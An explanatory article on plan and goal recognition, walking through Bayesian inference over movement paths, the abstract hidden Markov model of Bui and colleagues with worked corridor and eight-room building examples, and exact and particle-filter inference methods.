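# Inferring an agent's goals from its movement with hierarchical policy models

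## What plan recognition is and how a path becomes evidence

Plan recognition is working out what an agent is trying to do by watching what it does. The agent can be a person, vehicle, robot or game character, and the observer is usually a computer program. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2011; first appeared in 2002) defines the task as inferring an actor's plan from the actor's actions and their effects. When the evidence is movement, the observer often sees only the effects, which are the agent's positions from one moment to the next.

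A person steps out of an office into the middle of a corridor. The exit at the west end leads to the street, and the exit at the east end leads to the car park. The person is the agent, and the exit they want to reach is their goal. An observer cannot see the goal but can see the trajectory, which is the sequence of positions the person passes through. The corridor has nine floor tiles, numbered 1 to 9 from west to east, and the office door is at tile 5. If the trajectory so far is 5, 6, 7, most people would guess that the person is heading for the car park. Plan recognition is about how confident that guess should be and what justifies it.

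Researchers divide the problem by what they want the observer to infer. Activity recognition labels a stretch of raw sensor data, for example as "walking". Goal recognition infers the outcome the agent wants, which in the corridor is one of the two exits. Plan recognition infers the goal and the steps, past and future, that lead to it. In the navigation examples of *Real-Time Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turning left is an action, a destination is a goal, and a destination plus the ordered movements towards it is a plan. These boundaries depend on perspective, though. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, give the example of going to the bakery, which is a goal for somebody opening the front door but an action for somebody who wants bread. Movement through a building is similar, since crossing a room can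 be a step towards leaving it.

What a movement reveals also depends on whether the agent has an observer in mind. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) adopts a distinction that Cohen, Perrault and Allen made in 1981 between keyhole and intended recognition. In keyhole recognition, the agent acts as if nobody were watching, while in intended recognition it arranges its actions so that the observer will understand them. Van-Horenbeke and Peer add the case of an agent that tries to deceive the observer. Somebody leading a visitor to the car park might set off east with an exaggerated stride, and somebody shaking off a pursuer might do the same and then double back. The corridor example is a keyhole case because the person is simply leaving and does not adjust their steps for an observer.

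### From consistent plans to probable ones

In 1978, Schmidt and colleagues defined the problem as taking a sequence of actions, inferring the goal behind it, and organising the actions into a plan, a definition that *Models of Intervention* repeats. Early programs did this by matching actions against a library of known plans. In 1986, Henry Kautz and James Allen gave this matching a general logical form. Their recogniser looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action. *Advances in Goal, Plan and Activity Recognition* (Vered, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) credits them with the field's original definition, although Schmidt's came eight years earlier.

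Kautz gives an example with four possible purposes: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank. An observer who sees the agent get a gun can therefore conclude only that the agent is hunting or robbing a bank. If the agent then goes to a bank, an observer who prefers fewer plans concludes that it is robbing the bank. That single plan explains both actions, while the innocent explanation needs two plans, hunting and cashing a cheque.

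People cash cheques all the time and hardly ever rob banks, so two common plans may well be likelier than one rare one, but the theory can't account for this. Bui and colleagues likewise object that the method yields a set of possible plans and no way to tell which is more probable. Kautz conceded the point in the 1991 chapter, where he said a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can treat some plans as likelier than others from the start.

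Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman were the main advocates of that approach. They saw plan recognition as abduction, or reasoning from evidence to the best explanation, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, written in 1989 (Charniak and Goldman, 2013), they argued that probabilities are an obvious candidate for this task because abduction combines many pieces of evidence into a conclusion that is probable but not certain. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (Charniak and Goldman, 1991), they then divided the work into constructing the plans that could explain the actions and finding the most probable among them.

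By 1993 they were arguing that Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives, was the best way to do plan recognition as a whole. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first published in 1999) summarises the case. Bayesian inference keeps Kautz and Allen's preference for simple explanations when the hypotheses are equally likely. It can also choose between explanations that are equally simple but not equally likely, which counting plans cannot do.

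The drawback of using probabilities is that someone has to supply them. In their 1989 paper, Charniak and Goldman admitted that they would have liked to collect statistics but had no idea how. Their evidence was English text. Wimp3, the program in *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (2013), read stories word by word and computed, among other things, the probability that an action was part of a character's plan. It is hard to see what one would count to estimate that probability.

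In their 1995 paper *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, Pynadath and Wellman (2013) inferred a driver's plan from the car's movements. The observer sees the car's lane, position and speed on a three-lane highway, as well as the surrounding traffic, but not the driver's intended exit or preferred speed. A slow car directly ahead makes overtaking more probable even before the driver begins to change lanes. More generally, Pynadath and Wellman argued that an agent's circumstances are also evidence of its plan, because they affect which plan the agent would have had reason to form.

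### Bayes' rule in the corridor

For goals and paths, Bayes' rule reads:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any movement. P(path | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would take this path. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products for all candidate goals gives the posterior, P(goal | path). The formula omits the division, so it uses the sign ∝, which means "is proportional to".

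Suppose that three in four people who leave the office go to the street, so the prior is 0.75 for the west exit and 0.25 for the east. At each step, a person moves towards their exit with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, because people turn back for a forgotten key or stop to talk to a colleague. The observer sees the person step from tile 5 to tile 6. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that step gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the east exit and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for the west. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.35, gives posteriors of 0.57 for the east exit and 0.43 for the west. These become the priors for the next step, from tile 6 to tile 7.

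| Goal | Prior | Probability of a step east | After 5 → 6 | After 6 → 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West exit (street) | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| East exit (car park) | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The calculation is easier to follow as odds. The odds of the east exit against the west start at 1 to 3. A step east is four times as probable for somebody heading for the east exit as for somebody heading for the west, so it multiplies the odds by four. One step east makes them 4 to 3, and a second makes them 16 to 3. A step back west divides them by four. Under this model, two steps east and two steps back return the odds to 1 to 3, so the observer has no net evidence about which exit the person is heading for.

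Apart from the prior, the calculation's only inputs are the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If people in this corridor dawdle, and step towards their exit with probability only 0.6, the same two steps leave the east exit at 0.43 and the street is still the better guess. The conclusion differs because the model of how a person with a given goal moves has changed, and without some such model a path is not evidence for any goal.

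The observer therefore needs a model, which a designer can write by hand from a floor plan or a program can estimate from weeks of recorded movement. The designer can also assume that agents move efficiently, so that a detour from the route to a goal is evidence against that goal, and use a planning program to compute an efficient route for comparison. Alternatively, a program can practise reaching each goal and keep the behaviour it learns as the model. The cases in the following sections differ mainly in how their designers obtained the model.

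The result also depends on the list of candidate goals. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) defines the problem as a theory of the domain, a set of observations and a set of potential goals that is exhaustive and mutually exclusive. Exhaustiveness is a demanding requirement. If the person in the corridor is walking to a water cooler at tile 8, the rule still gives the car park a probability of 0.84, because it divides all the probability between the two exits. The posterior only measures how likely the candidates are relative to one another, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong.

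An agent's omissions can be evidence too. Goldman and colleagues imagine a space station where an operator opens a panel and starts a generator. Both actions fit a plan to raise the power supply and a plan to make more oxygen. If time passes and the operator never starts the oxygen equipment, the power plan becomes steadily more probable. Earlier recognisers did not use this evidence because they did not treat the observations as a sequence over time. A trajectory makes omissions easy to see because it shows which doors the agent walked past.

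### States, policies and Markov chains

Describing the policy models requires slightly more precise terms than "a person tends to move towards their exit". Most of these terms come from the study of decisions under uncertainty, and Bui and colleagues use them in the standard way.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, as detailed as the model requires. In the corridor, it is the tile the person stands on, and it could also include the direction they face. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as attempting a step east. The transition probability is the chance that taking a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. So far, every attempted step has succeeded. In a crowded corridor, one attempt in ten might fail, so attempting a step east from tile 5 would lead to tile 6 with probability 0.9 and leave the person on tile 5 with probability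 0.1.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy for reaching the car park is to try, at every tile, to step east with probability 0.8 and west with probability 0.2. A policy covers every tile a person might end up on, whereas a route is a fixed list of tiles and is useless once the crowd has pushed them off it.

Fix a policy, and the movement becomes a Markov chain: a random sequence of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The chance of going from state s to state s′ is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to s′:

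Pr(s′ | s) = Σₐ σ_π(s, a) σₐ(s, s′)

Here σ_π(s, a) is the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and σₐ(s, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. From tile 5 in the crowded corridor, a person following the car-park policy moves to tile 6 with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, moves to tile 4 with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and stays put with probability 0.10.

This gives the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. Because each move depends only on the current tile, the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. For the path 5, 6, 7, that is 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52, under the car-park policy, and 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.03, under the street policy. The ratio is 16 to 1, the same as without the crowd. Failing to move has probability 0.10 under both policies, so it does not change the posterior.

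Real observers seldom know the state exactly. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states the observer cannot see directly, together with a rule for how probable each observation is in each state. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) also introduces it as an extension of the Markov chain. In the corridor example, again without the crowd, a blurred camera might report only which way the person faces after each step, and be right nine times in ten. It would then report "east" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the person is going to the car park, and 0.26 if they are going to the street. Two reports of "east" raise the probability of the car park from 0.25 to 0.73, compared with 0.84 after two clear sightings.

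The corridor example now includes all the uncertainties that Bui and colleagues list for plan recognition: the agent does not always make the same choice, its actions do not always succeed, and the observer does not always see correctly. The goal affects the actions, the actions affect the states, and the states affect the camera's reports, so the observer has to reason backward from the reports to the goal.

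In a larger building, an observer can no longer predict a person's next step from only their current tile and final goal. Someone who turns back to the office for a coat walks west through tile 6 and, a minute later, walks east through it. They want the same exit both times, but their next step will probably differ because on the way back to the office they are following one policy inside another. Bui and colleagues therefore arrange policies in layers.

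## An eight-room building described as layers of policies

Bui and colleagues introduce these layers with a building of eight rooms. Each room is a five-by-five grid of cells, so the building has 200 cells. Neighbouring rooms share a door in the middle of their common wall. The building has four entrances, N, W, S and E, and a central door, C, connects its north and south wings. In one time step the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, unless a wall blocks it.

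An agent that has just entered at W and wants to leave at E must simultaneously choose a way out of the wing, a door out of the room, and the next cell to step to. Each choice has its own layer in the model.

| Level | Region | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The whole building | 4 | Leave the building by E |
| 2 | Each of the two wings | 3 per wing, 6 in all | Leave this wing by C |
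| 1 | Each of the eight rooms | 4 per room, 32 in all | Leave this room by the right-hand door |
| 0 | A single cell | 4 actions | Step right |

Each wing has three exits because it has two of the building's entrances and shares C with the other wing. In Bui and colleagues' figure of sample parameters, an agent at W that wants to reach E can head for C or S, so W and S must be in one wing and N and E in the other.

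A designer could skip the middle layers and write one policy per exit, as in the corridor, with each policy covering all 200 cells. That would take 4 × 200 = 800 rows of probabilities, the same number as the 32 room policies at 25 cells each. The layers don't save any writing in a building this small, but they let the observer ask about the agent's next door and its way out of the wing as well as its final exit. Agents with different final exits can also share a room policy, because "leave by the right-hand door" is the same behaviour wherever the agent goes afterwards.

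### The four parts of a policy

The corridor policies had no endings. If one policy is to start another and later take over again, each policy needs to specify where it can start and where it stops. Bui and colleagues define a local policy as a tuple ⟨S, D, β, σ⟩. For "leave this room by the right-hand door", the parts are:

- S, the applicable states, which are the 25 cells of the room. The policy can start in any of them.
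- D, the destination states, which are the cells just outside the room's doors. The policy can end only in one of these.
- β, the stopping probabilities. β(d) is the probability that the policy ends when the agent is at destination d. It is always above 0, and it is 1 for every destination outside S.
- σ, the selection function. σ(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in cell s.

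D contains the cells outside all the room's doors, although each policy is meant to reach only one of those doors. An agent heading for the right-hand door can drift out through another, and the policy ends there too. The four policies for a room therefore have the same S, D and β and differ only in σ.

Stopping probabilities below 1 are for destinations inside the region. Suppose a room has a coffee machine in one corner and the agent follows a policy of going there and staying for a while. The machine's cell belongs to both S and D, and with β = 0.2 the agent spends five time steps there on average before the policy ends.

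An abstract policy has the same four parts, but its selection function assigns probabilities to other policies. For "leave this wing by C", σ(s, π) is the probability of starting room policy π when the agent is in cell s. This probability can be above 0 only if π is applicable in s, since an agent cannot start crossing a room it is not in. Bui and colleagues treat a single action as a policy that always ends after one step, so the same definition covers every layer.

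A policy hierarchy is a sequence of sets, H = (Π₀, Π₁, …, Π_K). Π₀ contains the actions, and each higher set Π_k contains abstract policies that select from Π_{k−1}. In the building, K is 3. Bui and colleagues call the process of carrying out one top-level policy an abstract Markov model. If an observer sees the states only through noise, the model becomes an abstract hidden Markov model (AHMM). As in an ordinary hidden Markov model, the observation model ω(s, o) = Pr(o | s) gives the probability of observing o in state s.

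### A walk from W to E

The sample parameters give each of the four building policies a prior of 0.25. Suppose the agent starts at W and follows "leave by E". This building policy first selects a wing policy, perhaps "go to C" with probability 0.9 and "go to S" with probability 0.1. "Go to C" then selects a way out of the room, say the right-hand door with probability 0.8 and the back door with probability 0.2. The room policy selects a single step, and for the right-hand door a step right might have probability 0.5. Given "leave by E", the probability of selecting "go to C", the right-hand door and a step right is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

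The step always ends, and control then returns to the room policy. A policy can end only if the policy it started has just ended, and the chance that it then ends is its stopping probability for the agent's current state. If the agent is still inside the room, the room policy selects another step and the layers above it do not change. The table shows the rest of the walk.

| What happens | Room policy | Wing policy | Building policy |
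|---|---|---|---|
| The agent steps to another cell of the same room | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| It steps into the next room on the way to C | Ends; the wing policy selects a new one | Continues | Continues |
| It steps through C into the other wing | Ends; the new wing policy selects one | Ends; the building policy selects "go to E" | Continues |
| It steps out of the building at E | Ends | Ends | Ends |

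At every time step, policies end in order from the bottom level up to some level. New policies are then chosen from that level down. Knowing the highest level at which a policy ended is therefore enough to know which policies ended and which are still running.

The same procedure handles mistakes. If the agent leaves the first room by the back door when it meant to use the right-hand one, the room policy ends and the wing policy selects another room policy from the agent's new position. The model has no separate step for replanning. If the building policy had selected "go to S" and the agent had reached S, all three policies would have ended together, with the agent outside the building at the wrong exit.

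### Dividing the floor plan

Bui and colleagues build this hierarchy by dividing up the floor plan. The coarsest division treats the whole building as one region, the next splits it into the two wings, and the finest splits it into the eight rooms. The periphery of a region is the set of states outside it that connect directly to a state inside it. For a room, these are the cells just beyond its doors. The designer gives each region a set of policies that are applicable throughout the region, have the periphery as their destinations, and select only from the policies one level down. Every stopping probability is 1 because the whole periphery is outside the region.

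The division also lets an observer who knows the agent's positions determine the timing of every policy. Each cell inside the building belongs to exactly one room and one wing, so a room policy ends exactly when the agent leaves the room, and a wing policy ends exactly when it leaves the wing. Positions don't determine the timing in the coffee machine example, because an agent standing beside the machine may still be following the policy that brought it there or may have started another.

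When an agent crosses a boundary, the observer learns that a policy has ended but not which policy it was. An agent that leaves by the right-hand door was probably trying to, but it might have been heading for the back door. The observer may also be unsure when the agent crossed, because a camera that confuses neighbouring cells can leave it unclear which side of a door the agent is on.

A less obvious limitation is that the agent cannot change its mind partway. Suppose it is heading for S, remembers a meeting in the other wing and turns round in the middle of a room. In a region-based hierarchy, "go to S" runs until the agent leaves the wing, so the model can only treat the walk back as a series of improbable choices by a policy for reaching S. The general definition would let a designer make every cell a destination with a small stopping probability, but the observer could then no longer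 tell from the path when each policy ended.

Such changes of mind can be rational. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, found that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting one of these extended courses of action early. A sensible walker therefore has reason to act in ways that the region-based model handles badly.

### Why the path is not a Markov chain

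Every policy in the building selects based only on the current state. Even so, the path is generally not a Markov chain when there are two or more layers of policies above the actions. With a single layer it is, like the path in the corridor.

Suppose an agent in the middle of a room is following one of two room policies. Under "leave by the right-hand door", it steps right with probability 0.7 and left with probability 0.1. Under "leave by the left-hand door", these two probabilities are reversed. Under both policies, it steps up or down with the remaining probability of 0.2. One step ago, the observer thought the two policies equally probable, and has just seen the agent arrive in its present cell.

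If the agent arrived by stepping right, the right-hand policy now has probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. The probability that the next step is also to the right is 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1, or about 0.63. If the agent arrived in the same cell by stepping left, the right-hand policy has probability 0.125, and the probability of a step right is 0.125 × 0.7 + 0.875 × 0.1, or about 0.18. The forecast depends on the previous step as well as the current cell, so the sequence of cells is not a Markov chain.

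The previous step matters because it is evidence about which policy the agent is following, which the current position alone does not determine. Bui and colleagues explain that an agent's actions depend on its current intermediate intentions as well as its current state. The person who went back to the office for a coat is another example of this.

There are two ways to get a Markov chain back. One is to enlarge the state to include the agent's cell and its active policies at every level. That state is enough to predict the next step, though the observer can't see most of it. The other is to record the state less often. Bui and colleagues cite a 1978 result by Forestier and Varaiya, who studied a two-layer system and recorded its state only when a lower policy ended. The resulting sequence is Markov. In the building, this would mean keeping only the cells where the agent enters a new room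 while it follows a single wing policy, so that each room policy acts like one long step.

### Where the layers came from

Researchers first developed these layers to help machines plan. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward for each action in each state, and planning means finding the policy that collects the most reward over time. The search becomes slow when there are many states. Planners that worked without probabilities had long bundled actions into larger units, called macros, to reduce this problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty, describes how several groups extended macros to Markov decision processes in the 1990s, usually as local policies over a region of the state space.

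Sutton and colleagues call their version an option. It has an initiation set, a policy and a termination condition, which correspond to S, σ and β in the local policy. Their option "open the door" is available only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. They also treat single actions as one-step options, and note that a policy over options is unlikely to be Markov when written as a policy over single actions.

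The idea of using regions comes from Dean and Lin (1995) and from Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013), whose *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* first appeared in 1998. One of its examples is a maze of eleven rooms, in which a macro-action is a local policy that runs until the agent leaves the room. The agent commits to a macro-action on entering, so it makes decisions only at the doorways, and a planner can solve a much smaller problem that leaves out the interior cells. The plan may not be optimal, because the agent can choose only among the macro-actions it has. What the agent does in the middle of a room also depends on the door it came in by, so the same non-Markov behaviour appears in planning.

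These planners used the layers to save computation. Bui and colleagues use them to describe what an agent intends, which is a stronger claim, because somebody walking from W to E may never think "now I must leave this wing". The claim is fairly safe in a building, where the walls force anybody changing wings to go through C whether or not they think of it as a step. In an open square, a designer who drew regions would be guessing at how people divide up their walk.

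Two related models can express plans that the policy hierarchy handles awkwardly. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, replace policies with small programs called hierarchical abstract machines. A machine can act, call another machine, choose between next steps, or stop and return control to the machine that called it. They test this in a simulated world of hallways and obstacles with about 3,600 states. The top machine picks a direction at each intersection, four machines below it each handle travel along a hallway in one direction, and a further layer gets around obstacles by backing away or following a wall. After 866 seconds of conversion, a planner using these machines found a good policy in 185 seconds. Finding the optimal policy without them took 4,544 seconds.

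A machine keeps track of its place in its program, so it can specify "back away from the obstacle, then go forward" without checking the state in between. An abstract policy chooses again based on the current state each time a lower policy ends. Bui and colleagues show that any such set of machines can be converted into a policy hierarchy by adding each machine's place in its program to the state, so in theory the two are equally expressive. But the number of states grows exponentially with the depth of the calls, and they advise against doing recognition this way.

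The other related model is a kind of grammar, described in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013, first published in 2000). It represents a driver's plans as rules that expand a symbol into a sequence of others. For example, "drive" can become "pass, then drive", and "pass" can become "left, then right". The probability of each rule depends on the state, so overtaking becomes unlikely when the driver's intended exit is close. The full traffic model has 14 plans, 7 actions and 40 rules.

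Bui and colleagues' hierarchy matches a grammar with only two forms of rule. In X → YX, policy X starts policy Y and then resumes. In X → ∅, X ends. Pynadath and Wellman also allow X to start a fixed sequence of plans before it resumes. To get the same effect, Bui and colleagues would add compound policies, which run several lower policies in order regardless of the state. This works only if each policy in the sequence ends where the next can start.

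### What the model leaves out

The model's most visible omission is reward. Bui and colleagues describe recognition as the inverse of planning: a planner looks for the best policy given a reward, while an observer infers the policy from the agent's behaviour. They accept that behaviour can reveal something about an agent's rewards, but they choose not to model rewards or assume that the agent acts optimally, so that the model can track any behaviour, optimal or not. It can represent an agent that always takes the long way round to E as easily as one that takes the shortest route.

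However, nothing in the model explains its probabilities. Suppose a cupboard blocks the right-hand door of the first room. An observer who assumes that agents take efficient routes can predict from the new floor plan alone that they will now use the back door. The AHMM keeps predicting the right-hand door until somebody changes its probabilities. Assuming efficiency also has a drawback, since the observer must then decide whether an odd route reflects an odd goal or poor planning.

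The model also does not distinguish success from failure. A policy ends in one of its destination states, and the intended destination differs from the accidental ones only in how likely the agent is to reach it. Bui and colleagues connect this to Cohen and Levesque's account of intention, in which an intention can end without its goal being achieved. The definition of a room policy therefore does not include its goal. All four policies for a room have the same destinations, and "leave by the right-hand door" is the designer's name for the policy whose choices usually lead there.

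Bui and colleagues nonetheless see an advantage in the AHMM over earlier recognisers, most of which did not represent the current state. Without the state, a recogniser can't determine whether a new plan is an attempt to recover from a failed one or the next stage after a success. The AHMM represents where the old policy ended and whether the policy above it is still running, but it doesn't label the outcome a failure, so an observer has to add that label.

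The AHMM also allows only one top-level policy at a time. Somebody who is leaving by E and delivering letters to several offices on the way has two plans, and their route switches between them. The model has to combine both into one policy, such as "deliver the letters and leave by E", or treat every delivery as a detour. In their calculations, Bui and colleagues also assume that the top-level policy never ends or changes while the observer is watching.

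The last restriction is that a policy selects the policies below it based only on the current state. If the state is just the agent's position, this rules out any use of memory. An agent that has found a door locked will be just as likely to try it again the next time it enters the room. Sutton and colleagues note that an option of this kind also cannot end after a set number of steps, because its ending depends on where the agent is and not on how long the option has been running.

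A designer can avoid this by putting more into the state. For the person who went back for a coat, the state could record whether they have it yet. On reaching the office, they would then pick it up and turn round instead of repeatedly arriving as if for the first time. Pynadath and Wellman similarly include a driver's intended exit, preferred speed and aggressiveness in the state. But they found that hidden features like these, which the observer can't see, add more computation to inference than anything else does. A later version of the AHMM gives the policies themselves a memory.

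## Working out the exit from noisy sightings

For an agent heading to a given exit, the building model supplies the probability of each wing policy, door and step. An observer has to work in the opposite direction, inferring the probability of each exit from a series of noisy sightings.

This invented example simplifies Bui and colleagues' building. The north wing has exits N and W, the south wing has exits S and E, and the central door C joins the two wings. The sample parameters described earlier pair the exits differently. An agent in the north wing is heading for one of the four exits, each with a prior of 0.25. To reach N or W, it follows the wing policy for that exit, but to reach S or E, it must first follow "go to C".

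The observer sees the agent leave a room by its south door. An agent following "go to N" would do this with probability 0.1, one following "go to W" with probability 0.2, and one following "go to C" with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule then works as it did in the corridor.

| Exit | Wing policy | Prior | Probability of the south door | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Go to N | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
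| W | Go to W | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.11 |
| S | Go to C | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.42 |
| E | Go to C | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.42 |

The observer can now be fairly confident about the next part of the route, since "go to C" has a probability of 0.84, but it has learned nothing about whether the agent wants S or E. If the agent takes a second south door, with the same three probabilities, the probabilities of S and E rise to 0.48 each. Neither can rise above 0.5 before the agent reaches C, because agents bound for S and agents bound for E follow the same wing policy until then, so every step in the north wing is equally probable for both. If the priors had favoured S over E by three to one, the odds would have stayed at three to one all the way to C.

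At C, the wing policy ends and the building policy selects "go to S" or "go to E". The agent's movement in the north wing could not distinguish these two goals. Suppose the agent next takes a door in the south wing that it would choose with probability 0.7 under "go to S" and 0.2 under "go to E". The odds of S against E become 3.5 to 1, which puts S at about 0.78, ignoring the small chance that the agent wanted N or W and came through C by mistake.

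### The theorem behind the tie

Bui and colleagues prove a general result that accounts for the tie. Write π_t^k for the agent's level-k policy at time t, b_t^k for the state in which that policy started, and τ_t^k for the time at which it started. Let π_t^{>k} stand for all the policies above level k, and π_t^{<k} for all the policies below it together with the agent's current state. Theorem 1 is then:

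π_t^{>k} ⊥ π_t^{<k} | π_t^k, b_t^k, τ_t^k

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". If the observer knows which policy the agent is following at some level, and where and when that policy started, the higher policies add no information about the lower ones or the agent's position, and vice versa.

This is because a building policy affects the agent's steps only by choosing a wing policy at a particular place and moment. From then on, the wing policy runs the same way whatever the agent means to do afterwards.

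In the example, the middle level is the wing policy. If the agent has been in the north wing since the observer first saw it, the probability of each exit is

Pr(exit | path) = Σ Pr(exit | wing policy) × Pr(wing policy | path)

where the sum runs over the three wing policies, all starting at the same known place and time. The path appears only in the last factor, so all its evidence about the exit comes by way of the wing policy. Half of the agents following "go to C" want S, so S gets half of 0.84.

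The tie is exact only because everyone bound for S or E uses C. If one in ten of the agents bound for E instead left by W and walked round the outside, the probability of the south door would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for E and still 0.8 for S, so the observer would gain a little evidence for S. The theorem would still hold, but agents bound for the two exits would follow different mixtures of wing policies.

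All three conditions matter, because Bui and colleagues note that if any one of the three is unknown, there are models in which the higher policies influence the lower ones. Suppose the observer knows that the agent is crossing a room towards the south door but not how it entered. If agents bound for W usually come in from the east and agents bound for C from the north, then learning the wing policy changes the observer's estimate of where the agent is in the room. The starting time matters too, because two wing policies might start the same room policy in the same doorway, one early in the walk and the other late. Learning which of them is active then changes the estimate of how long the agent has been crossing the room, and so of how far it has got.

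### Drawing the model as a network

Bui and colleagues draw the AHMM as a dynamic Bayesian network to prove the theorem and design their algorithm. A Bayesian network is a diagram with one node for each uncertain variable and an arrow to each node from every variable it directly depends on. In a dynamic Bayesian network, the same nodes repeat at every time step, and some arrows run from one step to the next.

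At each time step, the AHMM has a node for the agent's state and a node for the noisy observation of it. For each level of the hierarchy, it also has a node for the policy and a true-or-false node for whether that policy has just ended.

The arrows in one group represent the rule for ending policies. They run into each true-or-false node from the policy at that level, the agent's state and the true-or-false node one level below. While the policy below is still running, only the arrow from the node below matters.

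The other group of arrows represents the rule for selecting policies. These arrows run into each policy node from the policy above, the agent's previous state, the previous policy at the same level, and the node for whether that previous policy ended. The arrows from the policy above and the state matter only if the previous policy has ended, while the arrow from the previous policy matters only if it has not.

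In each case, the value of one node determines which of the other arrows matter. Researchers call this context-specific independence. If the observer knows when every policy ended, it can delete the irrelevant arrows and merge the repeated nodes for each policy into one that covers the policy's whole duration, which turns the network into a tree. If the observer also knows the agent's positions, at most one route connects any two of the remaining unknown variables, and the time an exact calculation takes grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

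### Why noise makes the calculation grow

An observer that updates its conclusions with each sighting has to maintain a belief state. Here, the belief state is a joint probability distribution over K + 3 variables: the K + 1 current policies, the agent's state, and the highest level at which a policy has just ended. In general, the distribution needs an entry for every combination of values, so its size grows exponentially with the number of levels.

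When the observer knows the agent's positions and when each policy ended, the theorem applies at every level. Each policy then depends directly only on its neighbours in the hierarchy, so the belief state can be stored as a chain of small tables instead of one large table. The chain runs from exit to wing policy to room policy to action to next cell.

The building has four exit policies, three wing policies for the agent's wing, four room policies for its room, four actions and at most five possible next cells, including the current one because a wall may block the move. A full table would have 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 960 entries, while the chain has 4 + 12 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 64. Adding a fifth layer of four policies on top, to choose among the buildings of a campus, would increase the full table to 3,840 entries and the chain to 80. Bui and colleagues give the chain's general size as proportional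 to K times the square of the largest number of options at any level.

Updating the chain also takes little computation. When the agent moves, the program applies Bayes' rule, using the new cell as evidence about the action, the action as evidence about the room policy, and so on upwards. It stops at the first policy that has not ended, because the links above that policy stay the same. It then fills in new policies for the levels that ended, using the selection probabilities for the agent's current cell.

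At most steps only an action ends, since an agent has to cross a room to end a room policy and several rooms to end a wing policy. Bui and colleagues assume that the chance of a policy ending falls exponentially with each level up. Under that assumption, the average computation per step has a fixed limit, however many levels there are. They had already published this result for known positions, along with a first version of the method for noisy sightings, in *On the Recognition of Abstract Markov Policies* (2000).

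Noisy sightings usually destroy the chain structure. Suppose a blurred sighting leaves the observer unsure whether the agent has gone through a door. Each possibility has its own chain, but averaging the two doesn't usually give a chain, because any clue about the agent's cell is now also a clue about which history is correct, and the exits have different probabilities under the two histories. After a few more sightings, there are many possible histories to average over, and an exact calculation again has to work with a structure of exponential size.

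### Sampling the path and calculating the policies

The usual way to avoid such a calculation is to sample. A particle filter keeps a large set of weighted guesses, called particles, about what the observer cannot see. At each observation, it moves every particle forward at random according to the model, then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of that observation given the particle. It occasionally resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights. *Particle Filter Made Simple* (2025) describes this procedure as a sampled form of Bayes' rule.

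Without resampling, nearly all the weight ends up on a few particles and the rest are wasted, a problem called degeneracy. Bui and colleagues include a resampling step, which they call crucial for controlling the error over time.

A plain particle filter for the building would have to sample the cell, the action, the room policy, the wing policy, the exit and the endings. *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues, 2013; first published in 2000) lists inefficient sampling in high-dimensional spaces as one of the major drawbacks of particle filters. As the number of sampled variables grows, fewer particles have good values for all of them.

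The top-level policy never changes during the walk, so a plain particle keeps the same hypothesis about the exit throughout. While the agent is in the north wing, particles for S and particles for E fit the sightings equally well, but each round of resampling shifts their numbers slightly by chance. After enough rounds, one group can disappear. If the E particles disappear and the agent then turns towards E, the filter has no particle left that could represent that exit.

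Doucet and colleagues describe a remedy for models that become easy once some of the variables are known. The filter samples only those variables and calculates the rest exactly for each particle. This is Rao-Blackwellisation, after a theorem in statistics on which it relies. For any uncertain quantity X and any other variable Y,

Var(X) = Var(E[X | Y]) + E[Var(X | Y)]

so the variance of X is the variance of its average given Y, plus the average variance that remains once Y is known. Sampling both X and Y incurs both terms. Sampling Y alone and calculating the average of X incurs only the first, which can't be larger than the total.

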